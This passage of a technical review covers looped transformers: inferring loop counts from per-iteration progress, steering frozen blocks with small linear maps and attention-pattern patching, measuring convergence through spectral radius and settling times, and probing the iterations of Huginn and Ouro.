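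The same unevenness appeared on a public benchmark of running parities. With one iteration per bit, two of four runs trained on strings of up to 32 bits still got at least 96% of 128-bit strings entirely correct. The other two failed at 64 bits, and all four failed at 256 bits.

Fourth, a model can keep its method when the budget changes. Zhang and colleagues continued training already trained models on a different schedule. All four A₅ models that moved from n iterations to the shorter logarithmic schedule kept working, and their speed rose from 1.0 to 2.0. Four S₄ models that moved in the other direction slowed from 2.4 to 1.2. Speed therefore depends mainly on the most recent schedule and somewhat on the earlier one.

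### From speed back to the loop count

Rearranging the law gives an estimate of the training loop count:

T_train ≈ n_train / v

Suppose an observer has the weights of a model that combines permutations and knows that its training lists had up to 32 elements. The observer runs the model on such a list and finds that the first 4 results are correct after two iterations, the first 8 after four, and the first 12 after six. The speed is 2 results per iteration, so the observer estimates 32/2 = 16 iterations for the longest lists.

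A model trained with 8 iterations on lists of 16 would have the same speed, so the observer needs to know the training length. The next table gives the formula's results for several groups of models from Zhang and colleagues, all trained on lists of up to 32.

| Task and schedule | Measured v | Estimated T_train | Actual T_train at n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₄, 2n iterations | 0.51 | 63 | 64 |
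| S₄, n/2 iterations | 2.00 | 16 | 16 |
| S₄, logarithmic schedule | 2.00 | 16 | about 8 |
| S₄, logarithmic, then n iterations | 1.2 | 27 | 32 |
| A₅, n/4 iterations | about 2.5 | 13 | 8 |
| parity, n iterations | about 1.5 | 21 | 32 |

The first two rows agree almost perfectly, but the law comes from the same kind of data, so they don't test it independently. The models in the second and third rows all have a speed of 2, but their training counts differ by a factor of two, so speed alone isn't enough to distinguish the two groups.

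The formula also assumes that a model has one speed, but the eight-iteration model of Wu and colleagues has at least two speeds on its eight-hop walks. The formula gives the correct estimate of 8 for a walk at one node per iteration, but 4 for a walk at two nodes per iteration.

In other cases the training length depends on the loop count. Kohli and colleagues lengthened the chains in training until the model could no longer reach 95% accuracy. With six iterations the models learned chains of up to 13 hops, and with either seven or eight they learned 16, so a maximum of 16 hops alone does not distinguish seven iterations from eight. With a random count between two and eight, the model learned 22 hops, more than with any fixed count up to eight. Assuming two hops per iteration, the ratio for the model with a fixed count of eight, would give an estimate of 11 iterations for a model that never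 had more than eight.

### Testing the formula on the ring

The three models of Sesodia and colleagues provide a test of the law on a task that was not used to establish it. n_train could be either 15 or 8, because training included up to 15 hops but the shortest route on a ring of 16 is never longer than 8. The table gives results for both values, using the approximate number of hops per iteration on eight-hop questions.

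| Model | Hops per iteration | Estimate with n = 8 | Estimate with n = 15 | Actual T_train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | about 1 | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| 4 × 8 | about 1 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| 8 × 4 | about 2 | 4 | 7.5 | 4 |

With n = 8, the formula is right for the last two models but wrong by a factor of two for the first. With n = 15, it is nearly right for the first but wrong by almost a factor of two for the others. No other single value can work, because the first two models have about the same speed but different training counts.

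Including the slow start in the average speed doesn't solve the problem. The 2 × 16 model takes 12 iterations for 8 hops, an average of 0.67 hops per iteration, which gives estimates of 12 with n = 8 and 22.5 with n = 15. The estimate of 12 is the iteration at which the walk ends, because the formula returns T_use whenever n equals the length of the test walk. T_use matches T_train only if the model has no unused iterations.

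The law could still hold if the models take different routes. The 2 × 16 model moves forward even when going backward is shorter, so n = 15 is sensible for it. If the other two models took the shorter route, n = 8 would be right for them, and all three estimates would be within one iteration of the true value. But Sesodia and colleagues checked the direction only in the 2 × 16 model. Until someone checks the others, this explanation relies on choosing n after seeing the answer.

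Block size could instead explain part of the pattern, because the three models have the same effective depth and those with fewer iterations have larger blocks. The 4 × 8 model makes one hop per four layers, as does the 8 × 4 model, which makes two hops per eight-layer iteration. A fixed number of layers per hop would explain these two speeds as well as the budget law does, but not the speed of the 2 × 16 model, which needs only about two layers per hop. A cleaner test would train the same four-layer block with 4, 8 and 16 iterations on a ring large enough that no question has a shorter route in the opposite direction.

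### What the observer has to know first

To use the formula, an observer needs a task the model has learned and the correct result of every step. The observer also has to know which route the model takes, since this determines n. Speed can vary between inputs, so the observer has to measure it on many of them. None of this requires the training records.

The observer also needs facts that can't be found by running the model, including the longest inputs used in training and whether the number of iterations grew in proportion to input length. Another requirement is the lowest and highest speeds possible for the task, which Zhang and colleagues found only by training many models with known loop counts. A later round of training with a different schedule would also shift the estimate.

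Someone with access to all of these facts will usually know T_train already, so the law is more useful for checking a claimed loop count than for discovering an unknown one. Suppose a developer states that a model learned S₄ on lists of up to 32 elements, always with one iteration for every four elements. Its frontier should then advance about four positions per iteration, and a measured speed of one position per iteration would be a good reason to doubt the statement.

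## How the same weights do different things at different iterations

A measured speed reliably indicates the loop count only if the speed stays constant, and tied weights don't guarantee this. Every iteration applies the same matrices, but to a different hidden state, and the hidden state determines which tokens the model attends to.

Suppose a walk on a ring of ten nodes goes from node 3 to node 7 and then to node 1. The model stores the current node at the answer position, and W_Q and W_K give a score of 5 to the edge that starts at that node and 0 to the other nine edges. At iteration 1 the current node is 3, so the edge from 3 to 7 receives 94% of the attention, and the layer copies "7" to the answer position. At iteration 2 the current node is 7, so the same matrices give 94% of the attention to the edge from 7 to 1. If the state also contains the number of hops left, the same block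 can change the current node at one iteration and leave it unchanged at another.

We can't tell from this how much iterations differ in trained models, or whether the state selects the operation or only supplies the data for it.

### Models that change speed during a walk

Wu and colleagues trained their two-layer blocks on walks of one to eight hops through ten-node graphs, with a loss that depended only on the answer after the last iteration. To follow a walk, they ran the models on 5,120 eight-hop questions on unseen rings, applied the output head after every iteration, and recorded the most common prediction. The table shows how many hops this prediction was from the start. Models with the same number of training iterations differ only in their random seed.

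| Training iterations | Models | Hops from the start after each iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 of 12 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 8 | 2 of 12 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| 8 | 1 of 12 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8 |
| 8 | 1 of 12 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 8, 8, 8 |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 8 |
| 6 | 1 of 5 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 6 | 1 of 5 | 0, 2, 0, 0, 7, 8 |

The other three models with eight iterations also moved irregularly. The steady speeds of one and two nodes per iteration come from separately trained models, so they show only that the design and training budget don't determine the speed. The third and sixth rows are better evidence that one set of weights can do different things, because each of these models moves at both speeds within a single walk.

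These are the most common predictions over thousands of questions, so individual walks may differ. The output head's predictions can also fail to show progress that a probe would detect, as happened in most of Sesodia and colleagues' ring models.

### Steering a frozen block

To test whether the state causes such differences, Wu and colleagues took the six-iteration model that moves at both speeds and ran it on eight-hop questions. After the sixth iteration they changed the hidden state with a linear map J and ran the frozen block once more:

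h(7) = f(J(h(6))), with J(h) = h(D + AB) + b

D is a diagonal matrix, AB is a matrix of rank 48, and b is a bias. Together they have 25,088 parameters. J processes each token separately, so only the block can look up an edge elsewhere in the prompt.

They trained one version of J to make the block answer with the node one hop beyond the correct eight-hop answer, and another to make it answer with the node two hops beyond. Without J, a seventh iteration moved one hop further in 48.2% of cases, so this model doesn't reliably hold its answer. With the one-hop map, it moved one hop in 99.6% of cases, and with the two-hop map, it moved two hops in 98.2%. Neither the block nor the maps had been trained on these graphs. The state that entered the block therefore determined the move.

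The control weakens with repeated use. By the third use in a row, accuracy was 56.3% for the one-hop map and 23.6% for the two-hop map. After eight uses of the two maps in mixed order, accuracy was 10.1%, lower than the 17.1% that always repeating the original answer would score.

Accuracy over two uses also varied greatly between the five six-iteration models:

| How the model moves without J | One-hop map twice (%) | Two-hop map twice (%) |
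|---|---|---|
| two nodes per iteration (three models) | 18–23 | 85–98 |
| both speeds (the model above) | 94 | 68 |
| irregular jumps | 83 | 29 |

The three models that already move two nodes per iteration can repeat that move when controlled, but can hardly repeat a one-node move. This suggests that a map keeps working longer when it produces something the model already does, though five models are too few to be sure.

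Training J for repeated use extends its range but does not remove the limit. In separate models with eight-node graphs, Wu and colleagues trained J through iteration 16. On rings excluded from training, accuracy was 97.4% at iterations 9 to 16 but fell to 35.1% at iterations 17 to 32.

### Swapping attention patterns

J changes the whole hidden state, so these results don't show which part of the block responds to the change. An attention head computes αV, where α is the attention pattern (the softmax weights) and V is the values. Wu and colleagues used activation patching to separate α from V.

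In the test, the donor run is at node C, and its graph has an edge from C to D. The receiver run is at node A, and its graph has edges from A to B and from C to E. Without intervention, the receiver outputs B. If it gets the donor's complete head output, it should output D, as the donor does. If it gets only the donor's attention pattern, it should attend to the edge that starts at C but read that edge from its own graph, and so output E, which neither run would output by itself.

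Patching the pattern produced E in 77.8% of cases, and patching the output produced D in 80.9%. Both figures are averages over three models. Wu and colleagues selected these models because their readouts showed both one-node and two-node moves, so the figures come from favorable cases rather than typical ones.

Attention patterns can also switch the move that J selects. Replacing the second-layer patterns in a run with the one-hop map with those from a run with the two-hop map raised two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. In the model from the first steering experiment, the swaps succeeded in only 45.4% and 60.9% of cases, respectively. Attention patterns therefore account for much of the selection, but the rest of the state also affects it.

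Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on Ouro-2.6B with a graph walk in plain English. The model reads ten sentences about who passes a letter to whom, then has to name who holds it after a given number of passes. They first fine-tuned Ouro for 200 training steps on questions with one to four passes, using four iterations. They then froze the model and trained an unrestricted linear map, with 4.2 million parameters, on questions with one to eight passes. The map acts before iterations 2, 3 and 4. The table gives results for 256 questions with eight passes. All patches affect the same 16 of the block's 768 attention heads, only at iteration 4.

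| Condition | Correct answers out of 256 |
|---|---|
| no steering | 0 |
| full steering | 251 |
| no steering, patterns from the steered run | 248 |
| full steering, patterns from the unsteered run | 0 |
| no steering, values from the steered run | 0 |
| no steering, patterns from iteration 2 | 0 |

The attention patterns alone reproduce nearly all of the effect of steering. The iteration also matters, because patterns that the same heads produced at iteration 2 were useless at iteration 4 (last row).

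But this result comes from a single fine-tuned copy of Ouro, and J had been trained on eight-pass questions. Wu and colleagues couldn't rule out that the fine-tuning data included the test graphs. The experiment shows that a large looped model can learn to work this way, but not that the released Ouro does so on ordinary text.

### What training makes available

J might select moves that the block has already learned, or it might add new ones. To find out which, Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models with eight iterations, using the same starting weights and data within each pair. The loss for one model covered only the final answer, while the loss for the other also covered predicting hop t after iteration t. At a ninth iteration without J, all five models trained only on the final answer kept their answer, and all five that were also trained on the hops moved one node further.

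Wu and colleagues then froze the models and trained a separate J for each of three moves. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Training loss | Stay | One hop | Two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| final answer only | 100 | 66.5 | 50.5 |
| every hop | 100 | 100 | 13.2 |

Supervising every hop made the one-hop move perfectly controllable and the two-hop move much less controllable. The two-hop difference had the same direction in all five pairs. The maps had the same form and training, so the difference must come from the blocks. This supports the view that J mostly selects among learned moves, though a more flexible map might succeed where these failed.

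A test on Ouro, with one model per training method, supports the same conclusion. Each step of the task deletes a pair of neighboring antonyms from a word list. On questions about the fifth to eighth deletion, J brought the model trained on final answers to 98.0% and the model trained on every step to 7.8%. Intermediate supervision seems to tie the block to one step per iteration, which makes its iterations easier to interpret but harder to redirect.

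### A cue that marks the next operation

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) isolates a part of the hidden state that does some of this selecting. The paper's models receive a starting entity and a list of relations to apply in order, and are trained on chains of up to 11 hops. In the models based on Fan and colleagues' design, the answer position holds the current entity and attends to the next relation in the list at each iteration.

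A relation's hidden state changes once the model has used it. Liang and colleagues compared the "live" state, at the iteration when the model needs the relation, with the "consumed" state two iterations later, and averaged the difference over many examples. When they replaced the live state of the fourteenth relation in a longer list with its consumed state, the model skipped that relation, and accuracy on that hop fell to 9.4%. Adding the average difference back restored it to 93.8%, its level without any intervention, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. These interventions changed only a marker of whether the relation was still to be used, not the relation itself. The marker serves a similar purpose to the program counter in the hand-built processor of Giannou and colleagues.

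Models based on the design of Kohli and colleagues have a comparable marker on the entities they compute. After several more iterations, the output head could still decode one such entity correctly in 96.9% of cases, but the model's score for the next hop had dropped from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a single direction to the state raised the score to 0.698. So even if the right node can be found in the hidden state at iteration 5, iteration 6 may not be able to use it.

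The markers also weaken at later relations. In the first kind of model, the difference between live and consumed states was about 28 up to the fifteenth relation but only 9.1 at the twenty-third. A similar decay could explain why J stops working after a few uses, but Liang and colleagues studied different models.

These results mean that the block's weights limit which moves are possible, but an observer needs the states that enter the block to tell which move each iteration makes. Without those states, the observer can't convert between the number of hops and the number of iterations. A small map like J, stored outside the block, could double the number of hops per iteration without changing any of the block's weights.

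### How much the routing changes in language models

Most of this evidence comes from small models on artificial tasks. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) looked for changes between iterations in eight released models, including Huginn and four versions of Ouro, on ordinary prompts such as math problems and questions about text passages. They used eight statistics to summarize where each attention head in the last layer of the block attends. They then divided how far a head's statistics move between iterations by how far apart the statistics of different heads are. A ratio near 0 means a head keeps its role, and a ratio near 1 means it has no stable role.

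The ratios ranged from 0.02 to 0.44, with the highest in Ouro-1.4B. Removing a drift common to all heads lowered that model's ratio to 0.24. The remainder in the Ouro models was nearly the same for every prompt, so it looks more like a fixed adjustment for each iteration than a response to the prompt.

The heads' movement correlated with the size of the change in the hidden state at 0.91 to 0.99. Blayney and colleagues prove that, with tied weights and bounded inputs, a layer's attention pattern can change between iterations by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input, so the pattern has to settle when the state does.

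These findings are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, because a head can keep the same role while reading different information at each iteration. For example, a head that always looks up the edge starting at the current node keeps that role as the current node changes during a walk. But the findings are evidence against the idea that heads in these models take on a completely different role at each iteration, at least in the layer that Olszowiec and colleagues measured. Image models may behave differently. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) shows examples in which the same head focuses on clearly different parts of a picture at steps 1, 4, 8 and 12.

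In a mixture-of-experts model, the hidden state can also select which weights are used. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) finds that the number of different experts a token reaches over all iterations grows with the number available. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) reports that a model with Huginn's design uses different experts at different iterations. However, *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) notes that a router shared by all iterations can pick nearly the same experts every time. To avoid this, it gives each layer a separate router for every iteration. These routers are per-step parameters, so an observer with the weights could count them.

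## Convergence and the number of iterations that still matter

An observer who has all the weights can look for T_use, the number of useful iterations, by running the block for many more iterations than usual and noting when the result stops changing. This does not require knowing what any single iteration does, and it also works on ordinary text, which has no known intermediate answers.

The observer can measure convergence in three ways that often disagree: how the output changes with the loop count, how far the hidden state moves at each iteration, and how fast the block shrinks small deviations from the final hidden state.

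### Running the block for longer

In a sweep over the loop count, the observer applies the coda after every iteration and records the output. For a single input, T_use is the first iteration after which the answer does not change for the rest of the sweep.

The loss rarely stops changing altogether, so it requires a tolerance. The exponential decay that Prairie and colleagues found has the form

loss(T) = L_∞ + Z e^(−zT)

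where L_∞ is the floor and Z and z are fitted constants. The improvement still to come falls to ε after ln(Z/ε)/z iterations, so a stricter tolerance always gives a larger T_use.

Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, ran a long sweep on Tiny Recursive Models, small looped networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly updating two hidden states. One version moves information between the cells of a Sudoku with attention, and the other does so with an MLP. Both normally stop after 16 steps. The researchers let them continue to 512 steps on 1,000 hard Sudokus, with the same weights. (They first had to raise the limit in the settings, because the program resets the hidden states once a run reaches the limit.)

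| | Attention version | MLP version |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by step 16 | 59.2% | 74.4% |
| Solved by step 512 | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Median first solution, for puzzles solved after step 16 | step 62 | step 43 |
| Solved puzzles that never lost their solution | 859 of 875 | 919 of 919 |

All 16 puzzles that lost their solution had regained it by step 512. More than two thirds of the failures at step 16 were therefore unfinished computations.

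T_use varies widely between puzzles. The MLP version solved most of its puzzles within the normal limit, at a median of 3 steps, but others took hundreds. A sweep also cannot show what happens after its last step. The two versions left 125 and 81 puzzles unsolved at step 512, and more steps might have solved some of them.

### How far the state moves

The relative update measures the change in the hidden state at iteration t:

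δ(t) = ‖h(t) − h(t−1)‖ / ‖h(t−1)‖

At step 16 of the attention version, the median update of one of the two hidden states was 0.025 for puzzles the model had already solved and 0.763 for those it would solve later, so one could recognize an unfinished run without knowing the solution. But the puzzles that stayed unsolved through step 512 also had large updates at step 16, so a large update doesn't show whether more steps will help.

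It is also hard to tell from the updates that a solution is near. For puzzles solved after step 16, the updates stayed roughly constant in size until the solution appeared. At that step, the median update of the other hidden state jumped from 0.238 to 0.878, and then the updates to both states quickly shrank.

Small relative updates can be misleading too. If the state grows by the same vector at every iteration, starting from zero, then δ(t) = 1/(t−1). This falls to 1% at iteration 101, although the state is still changing by the same amount each time. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports such growth in looped models that don't normalize the residual stream.

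Even a state that converges may be further from its limit than its latest update suggests. If each update is ρ times as large as the one before, the remaining updates add up to ρ/(1−ρ) times the latest one. After an update of size 0.001, the remaining distance is 0.001 if ρ is 0.5, 0.009 if ρ is 0.9, and 0.099 if ρ is 0.99. An observer therefore needs both ρ and the size of the latest update to estimate the remaining distance.

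### Settling time near a fixed point

Let h* be a fixed point of the block, and let d(t) = h(t) − h* be the deviation from it. For small deviations,

d(t+1) ≈ J d(t)

where J is the derivative of the block at h*, also called its Jacobian. If the hidden state were a single number, J would be a single number too. With J = ρ between 0 and 1, the deviation after T iterations is ρ^T times the original one. It shrinks to a fraction ε of its original size when

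ρ^T = ε, which gives T = ln(ε) / ln(ρ)

For a thousandfold reduction, ε is 0.001:

| ρ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 10 | 66 | 135 | 688 |

A real model's hidden state has thousands of numbers per token, so J is a large matrix. J multiplies a deviation along any of its eigenvectors by the corresponding eigenvalue. A typical deviation is a mixture of many eigenvectors, and the part with the largest eigenvalue magnitude shrinks most slowly and eventually dominates, so the ρ in the formula is this largest magnitude, called the spectral radius. A negative eigenvalue makes the state alternate between two sides of the fixed point, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes it spiral inward. If the spectral radius is above one, some deviations grow and the fixed point is unstable.

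The matrix J is usually too large to compute. The two hidden states in the Sudoku models of Krishna and colleagues have 99,328 numbers in total, so J has almost ten billion entries. However, automatic differentiation can compute the product of J with one vector v, a Jacobian-vector product, without constructing J. This costs a small multiple of one iteration. The spectral radius then takes four steps to estimate:

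1. Run the loop until the updates are negligible.
2. Choose a random vector v of length one.
3. Compute Jv, record its length, rescale it to length one, and use the result as the next v.
4. Repeat this k times and take the geometric mean of the recorded lengths, which equals ‖J^k v‖^(1/k) for the original v.

As k grows, this mean approaches the spectral radius. Averaging is necessary because the individual lengths can keep fluctuating when the largest eigenvalues are complex.

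Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, used this method on small models based on the design of Prairie and colleagues and found that the results differed from the eigenvalues of the full matrix by at most 0.008. An error of that size has little effect on the iteration count when the radius is near 0.5 but a large effect near 1, where a thousandfold reduction takes 381 iterations at a radius of 0.982 and 688 at 0.99.

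His measurements also let us check the formula. Each iteration in these models keeps a fixed share of the old state and adds the block's output. The models below have random weights and 32 numbers, or channels, per token.

| Share of the old state kept | Spectral radius ρ | Iterations to settle (T) | T × (−ln ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every channel | 0.901 | 168 | 17.5 |
| 0.5 in 31 channels, 0.99 in one | 0.991 | 1,535 | 13.9 |
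| rising from 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.989 | 1,326 | 14.7 |
| 0.99 in every channel | 0.997 | 5,014 | 15.1 |

According to the formula, the last column should be ln(1/ε), which is the same for every model with the same tolerance. The values in that column vary by about a quarter, while the settling times vary by a factor of 30, so the formula accounts for most of the difference in settling times. A single slow channel out of 32 makes settling take nine times as long.

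When Buehlmaier set the share to 0.9 and tried ten random initializations, two of the loops had not reached a fixed point after 20,000 iterations. Their states stayed bounded but kept changing, so there was no settled state at which to compute J.

### Growth before decay

The spectral radius of J describes how deviations behave over many iterations, while the spectral norm is the largest factor by which J can stretch a deviation in a single iteration. The norm is never smaller than the radius and can be much larger.

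Buehlmaier illustrates this with a deviation of two numbers, (a, b), which each iteration turns into (0.9a + 5b, 0.9b). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the formula gives 66 iterations for a thousandfold reduction. But the deviation (0, 1) becomes (5, 0.9), then (9, 0.81), and grows to a length of about 19.4 at iterations 9 and 10. It first falls below 0.001 at iteration 128, about twice as many iterations as the formula gives. To an observer who stopped after nine iterations, the loop would appear to be diverging.

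The same kind of growth occurs in neural networks. Among Buehlmaier's random models that keep 0.3 of the old state, those that settled had an average spectral norm of 1.88 and an average spectral radius of 0.84. A loop can therefore settle even when its spectral norm is above one.

Krishna and colleagues measured the norm by multiplying a vector alternately by J and its transpose. For puzzles the attention version had solved, the median norm at step 512 was about 27. At the same states, J shrank deviations along the model's own direction of motion to between 0.25 and 0.31 of their size. When they nudged solved states in the direction J stretches most, the disturbance grew 24-fold in one step but fell to a tenth of its original size within 16 steps. In the MLP version, it grew 6.6-fold and was still 1.9 times its original size after 16 steps. The confidence interval for the 1.9 figure runs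 from 0.87 to 2.74, so it isn't clear whether the disturbance had begun to die out.

A strong reduction in one step can lead to an underestimate of how many steps matter. A nudge along the MLP version's own direction of motion shrank to half its size in one step. If every step did the same, a thousandfold reduction would take 10 steps. But 18% of the nudge remained after 16 steps, an average factor of 0.90 per step, and at that rate the reduction would take about 65 steps. These figures are medians over many states, so individual runs differ, but a reliable estimate requires tracking a nudge over many steps.

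### Slow oscillations and the length of a step

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, explain why one slow oscillation can delay the whole hidden state. They split the deviation from a fixed point into an oscillating part u and the rest, e:

u(t+1) = S u(t)
e(t+1) = A e(t) + B u(t)

The matrix S rotates or flips u and shrinks it by a factor r per iteration, A describes how e would evolve by itself, and B describes how u pushes on e. Suppose that e by itself would halve at every iteration, while u shrinks by only 10%. The push from u continues after the original e has gone, so e also ends up shrinking by only 10% per iteration. In general, if u is the slower part and affects e at all, the time for e to fall below a small size δ is

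T = ln(1/δ) / (−ln r) + a bounded correction

This is the earlier formula with r in place of ρ. If r is exactly 1, e never settles.

To test this, the researchers took runs of trained puzzle solvers that were already close to a correct solution, removed the oscillating part once, and let the unmodified models continue. The models settled earlier, by about as many steps as predicted from J. Removing the slowest part's contribution shortened the median settling time by about a quarter in FPRM, whose state alternates between two sides of the fixed point, and an eighth in HRM, whose state spirals.

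The model can do without the oscillation only once its answer is stable. When Park and Rusch repeatedly halved the alternating part of FPRM's updates before that point, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1). Doing so afterward changed nothing. Slow movement late in a run may therefore be unnecessary even if the same kind of movement was useful earlier.

They also compared settling times across four models: HRM, FPRM, an "equilibrium reasoner" called EqR, and their own design, QRR. They searched for fixed points, which they call roots, using Anderson acceleration, which here combined six recent states to extrapolate where the loop was heading. They kept only the certified roots that decoded to the correct Sudoku solution. Then they ran each model normally and recorded when its state came within a relative distance of 0.001 of the root and stayed there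 for another 84 to 96 layer evaluations.

The number of layer evaluations per step varies between models. QRR and FPRM use two. HRM uses 24, in two cycles of 12 evaluations each. EqR uses 42, in three cycles that each make seven passes through two layers.

| Model | Layer evaluations per step | Median settling time in layer evaluations | The same in steps | Puzzles with a correct root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
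| QRR | 2 | 122 | 61 | 89.6% |
| FPRM | 2 | 234 | 117 | 90.4% |
| EqR | 42 | 672 | 16 | 86.1% |
| HRM | 24 | 1,032 | 43 | 55.2% |

EqR needs the fewest steps but more than five times as many layer evaluations as QRR. The same computation can be divided into different numbers of steps, since f⁸ = (f²)⁴, so layer evaluations are a better unit than steps for comparing models. The Tiny Recursive Models in the long Sudoku sweep use the same cycle settings as EqR, so a late solution at step 62 takes about 2,600 layer evaluations.

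### Settled states and correct answers

A loop can settle on a wrong answer. FPRM stops when its hidden state has almost stopped changing. On a large set of difficult Sudokus, it always stopped within its limit of 35,000 steps, but 8.9% of its answers were wrong. In QRR, 2% of runs never stopped, but 0.1% of those that did had a wrong answer. On mazes with a single solution, the error rates were similar, at 1.8% for FPRM and 1.5% for QRR.

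The answer can be correct while the hidden state is still changing. Krishna and colleagues found that the solution typically appears in the same step in which one of the hidden states changes most. Some of this change may never affect the answer. Park and Rusch designed QRR so that it can rotate the numbers for each token in a certain way without affecting the output, and its stopping test ignores these rotations. A variant that allowed only one common rotation for all tokens still solved 91.3% of the Sudokus but never passed its stopping test, so someone who looked only at its hidden state would conclude that it never finishes.

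Settling and answering separate most clearly in a model that Buehlmaier trained to copy a symbol to the position seven places later. Each position could attend only to itself and the position before it, so the symbol could move only one place per iteration and H was 7. The model always ran for eight iterations in training. The table shows its accuracy with other loop counts. Guessing gives about 7%.

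| Iterations | 6 or fewer | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | chance | 100% | 89% | 42% | chance |

Starting from its state at iteration 8, the model took another 56 to 64 iterations to settle, and it had stopped producing the correct answer long before then. Training had made the fixed point more stable, lowering the spectral radius from 0.84 to 0.72. The final layers could not decode the symbol from the settled state, though a separately trained probe might.

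The strict definition sets T_use for this model at the iteration where the output reaches its final, wrong value. An observer who wants to know when the model is useful therefore also has to check its answers.

### Why settling doesn't reveal T_train or H

In the copying model, the accuracy sweep points to T_train, as the loss curve did for Kolokolov's fixed model. The 56 to 64 additional iterations the model takes to settle would not lead an observer to the T_train value of eight.

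Random loop counts again removed the peak. When Buehlmaier drew the count between 7 and 16, accuracy was high throughout that range and fell outside it, so a sweep could recover the range but not a single count.

QRR's stopping times also show no obvious effect of the number of steps used in training. During training, it ran for at most 72 steps on each Sudoku, in 12 segments of six. Afterwards it stopped at a median of 27 steps, but 5% of the runs that stopped needed 865 steps or more. The number of steps depends on how quickly the state approaches a solution to the particular puzzle, and training doesn't fix this at one value.

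The number of task steps is just as hard to recover. A Sudoku has no single value of H, but the number of times a conventional solver backtracks is a rough substitute. In the long Sudoku sweep, the attention version tended to solve puzzles that required more backtracking slightly earlier (rank correlation −0.10). On 42,023 other Sudokus, Park and Rusch found positive correlations between backtracking and stopping time, 0.37 for QRR and 0.20 for FPRM. The first set came entirely from a list of particularly hard puzzles, which may partly explain the difference. In neither case could an observer estimate a conventional solver's work from the number of iterations.

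### Training a language model to settle

Developers can also deliberately make a loop settle. Yang and colleagues do this with STARS, a training method that penalizes a large spectral radius. At each training step, the program draws a loop count t at random, runs the model for t iterations, and minimizes

(1 − λ) × (ordinary loss) + λ × ‖Jv‖²

Here J is the derivative of the block at the current state, which need not be a fixed point, and λ is usually 0.1. The vector v comes from power iteration, the repeated multiplication by J described above, but the researchers multiply only once to save time.

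This makes the penalty a poor measurement of the spectral radius. The published algorithm starts from a random vector, so a single multiplication measures the typical stretch over all directions. For example, a symmetric matrix with one eigenvalue of 2 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.5 has a spectral radius of 2, but its root-mean-square stretch of a random vector is only about 0.50. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is noisy for individual examples but argue that it still pushes training in the right direction on average.

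The first test of STARS used a one-layer block that adds four-digit numbers. Accuracy stayed at 100% at every loop count tested, and the hidden state converged to a fixed point. A penalty on the distance between successive hidden states, used in place of STARS, had almost no effect. A λ of 0.15 or more made the addition task hard to learn, so pushing too strongly toward stability can prevent useful computation.

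They then fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B on 400,000 math problems. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on five math benchmarks.

| Model | 2 iterations | 4 iterations | 8 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| original Ouro-1.4B | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

Between four and eight iterations, accuracy fell by 17.5 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 8.6 with STARS, which took about twice as long to train. Yang and colleagues found that the random loop counts and the penalty both helped, so some of this improvement comes from the counts. Accuracy with STARS was still lower at eight iterations than at two, so the method slows the decline but doesn't produce a plateau.

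All three averages are highest at four iterations, the number Ouro normally uses. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the original model scored 76.9% with two iterations and 75.2% with four. The best count depends on the benchmark, and an observer who tested only GSM8K would underestimate Ouro's usual count. A method like STARS can also remove evidence of the loop counts the developers used by working well. If accuracy is 100% at every count, as on the addition task, an observer can't tell from a sweep which ones they used.

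*Quantizing Looped Transformers* (Li, 2026) measured Huginn's spectral radius after 32 iterations on 30 prompts. The mean was 1.064, and the radius was above one on nine prompts. For those nine, the settling formula gives no meaningful answer, because ln(ρ) is positive and the linear approximation predicts growth. A radius above one doesn't prove that the loop never settles. Buehlmaier's copying model settled on two inputs where its radius at iteration 8 was 1.24 and 1.66. The radius describes long-run behavior only when measured at a fixed point, and the hidden states of some language models cycle instead of reaching a fixed point.

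## Reading the iterations of Huginn and Ouro

Huginn and Ouro are the open looped language models that researchers have examined most closely. Researchers can inspect every hidden state of both, but the models differ in design and training. Huginn receives the text again at every iteration. Its developers trained it with random loop counts and scored only the output after the last iteration. Ouro receives the text once. Its developers trained it with four iterations and scored a prediction after each one.

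### Looking for intermediate results in Huginn

Arithmetic is one of the few language model tasks with obvious intermediate results. To compute 2 × 3 + 1, a person first gets 6 and then 7. If Huginn does the same inside its loop, 6 should become readable a few iterations before 7.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*. They prompted Huginn to give only the answer, so it could not write down the 6, and ran it for 16 iterations. They read the states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes each state through Huginn's two coda layers.

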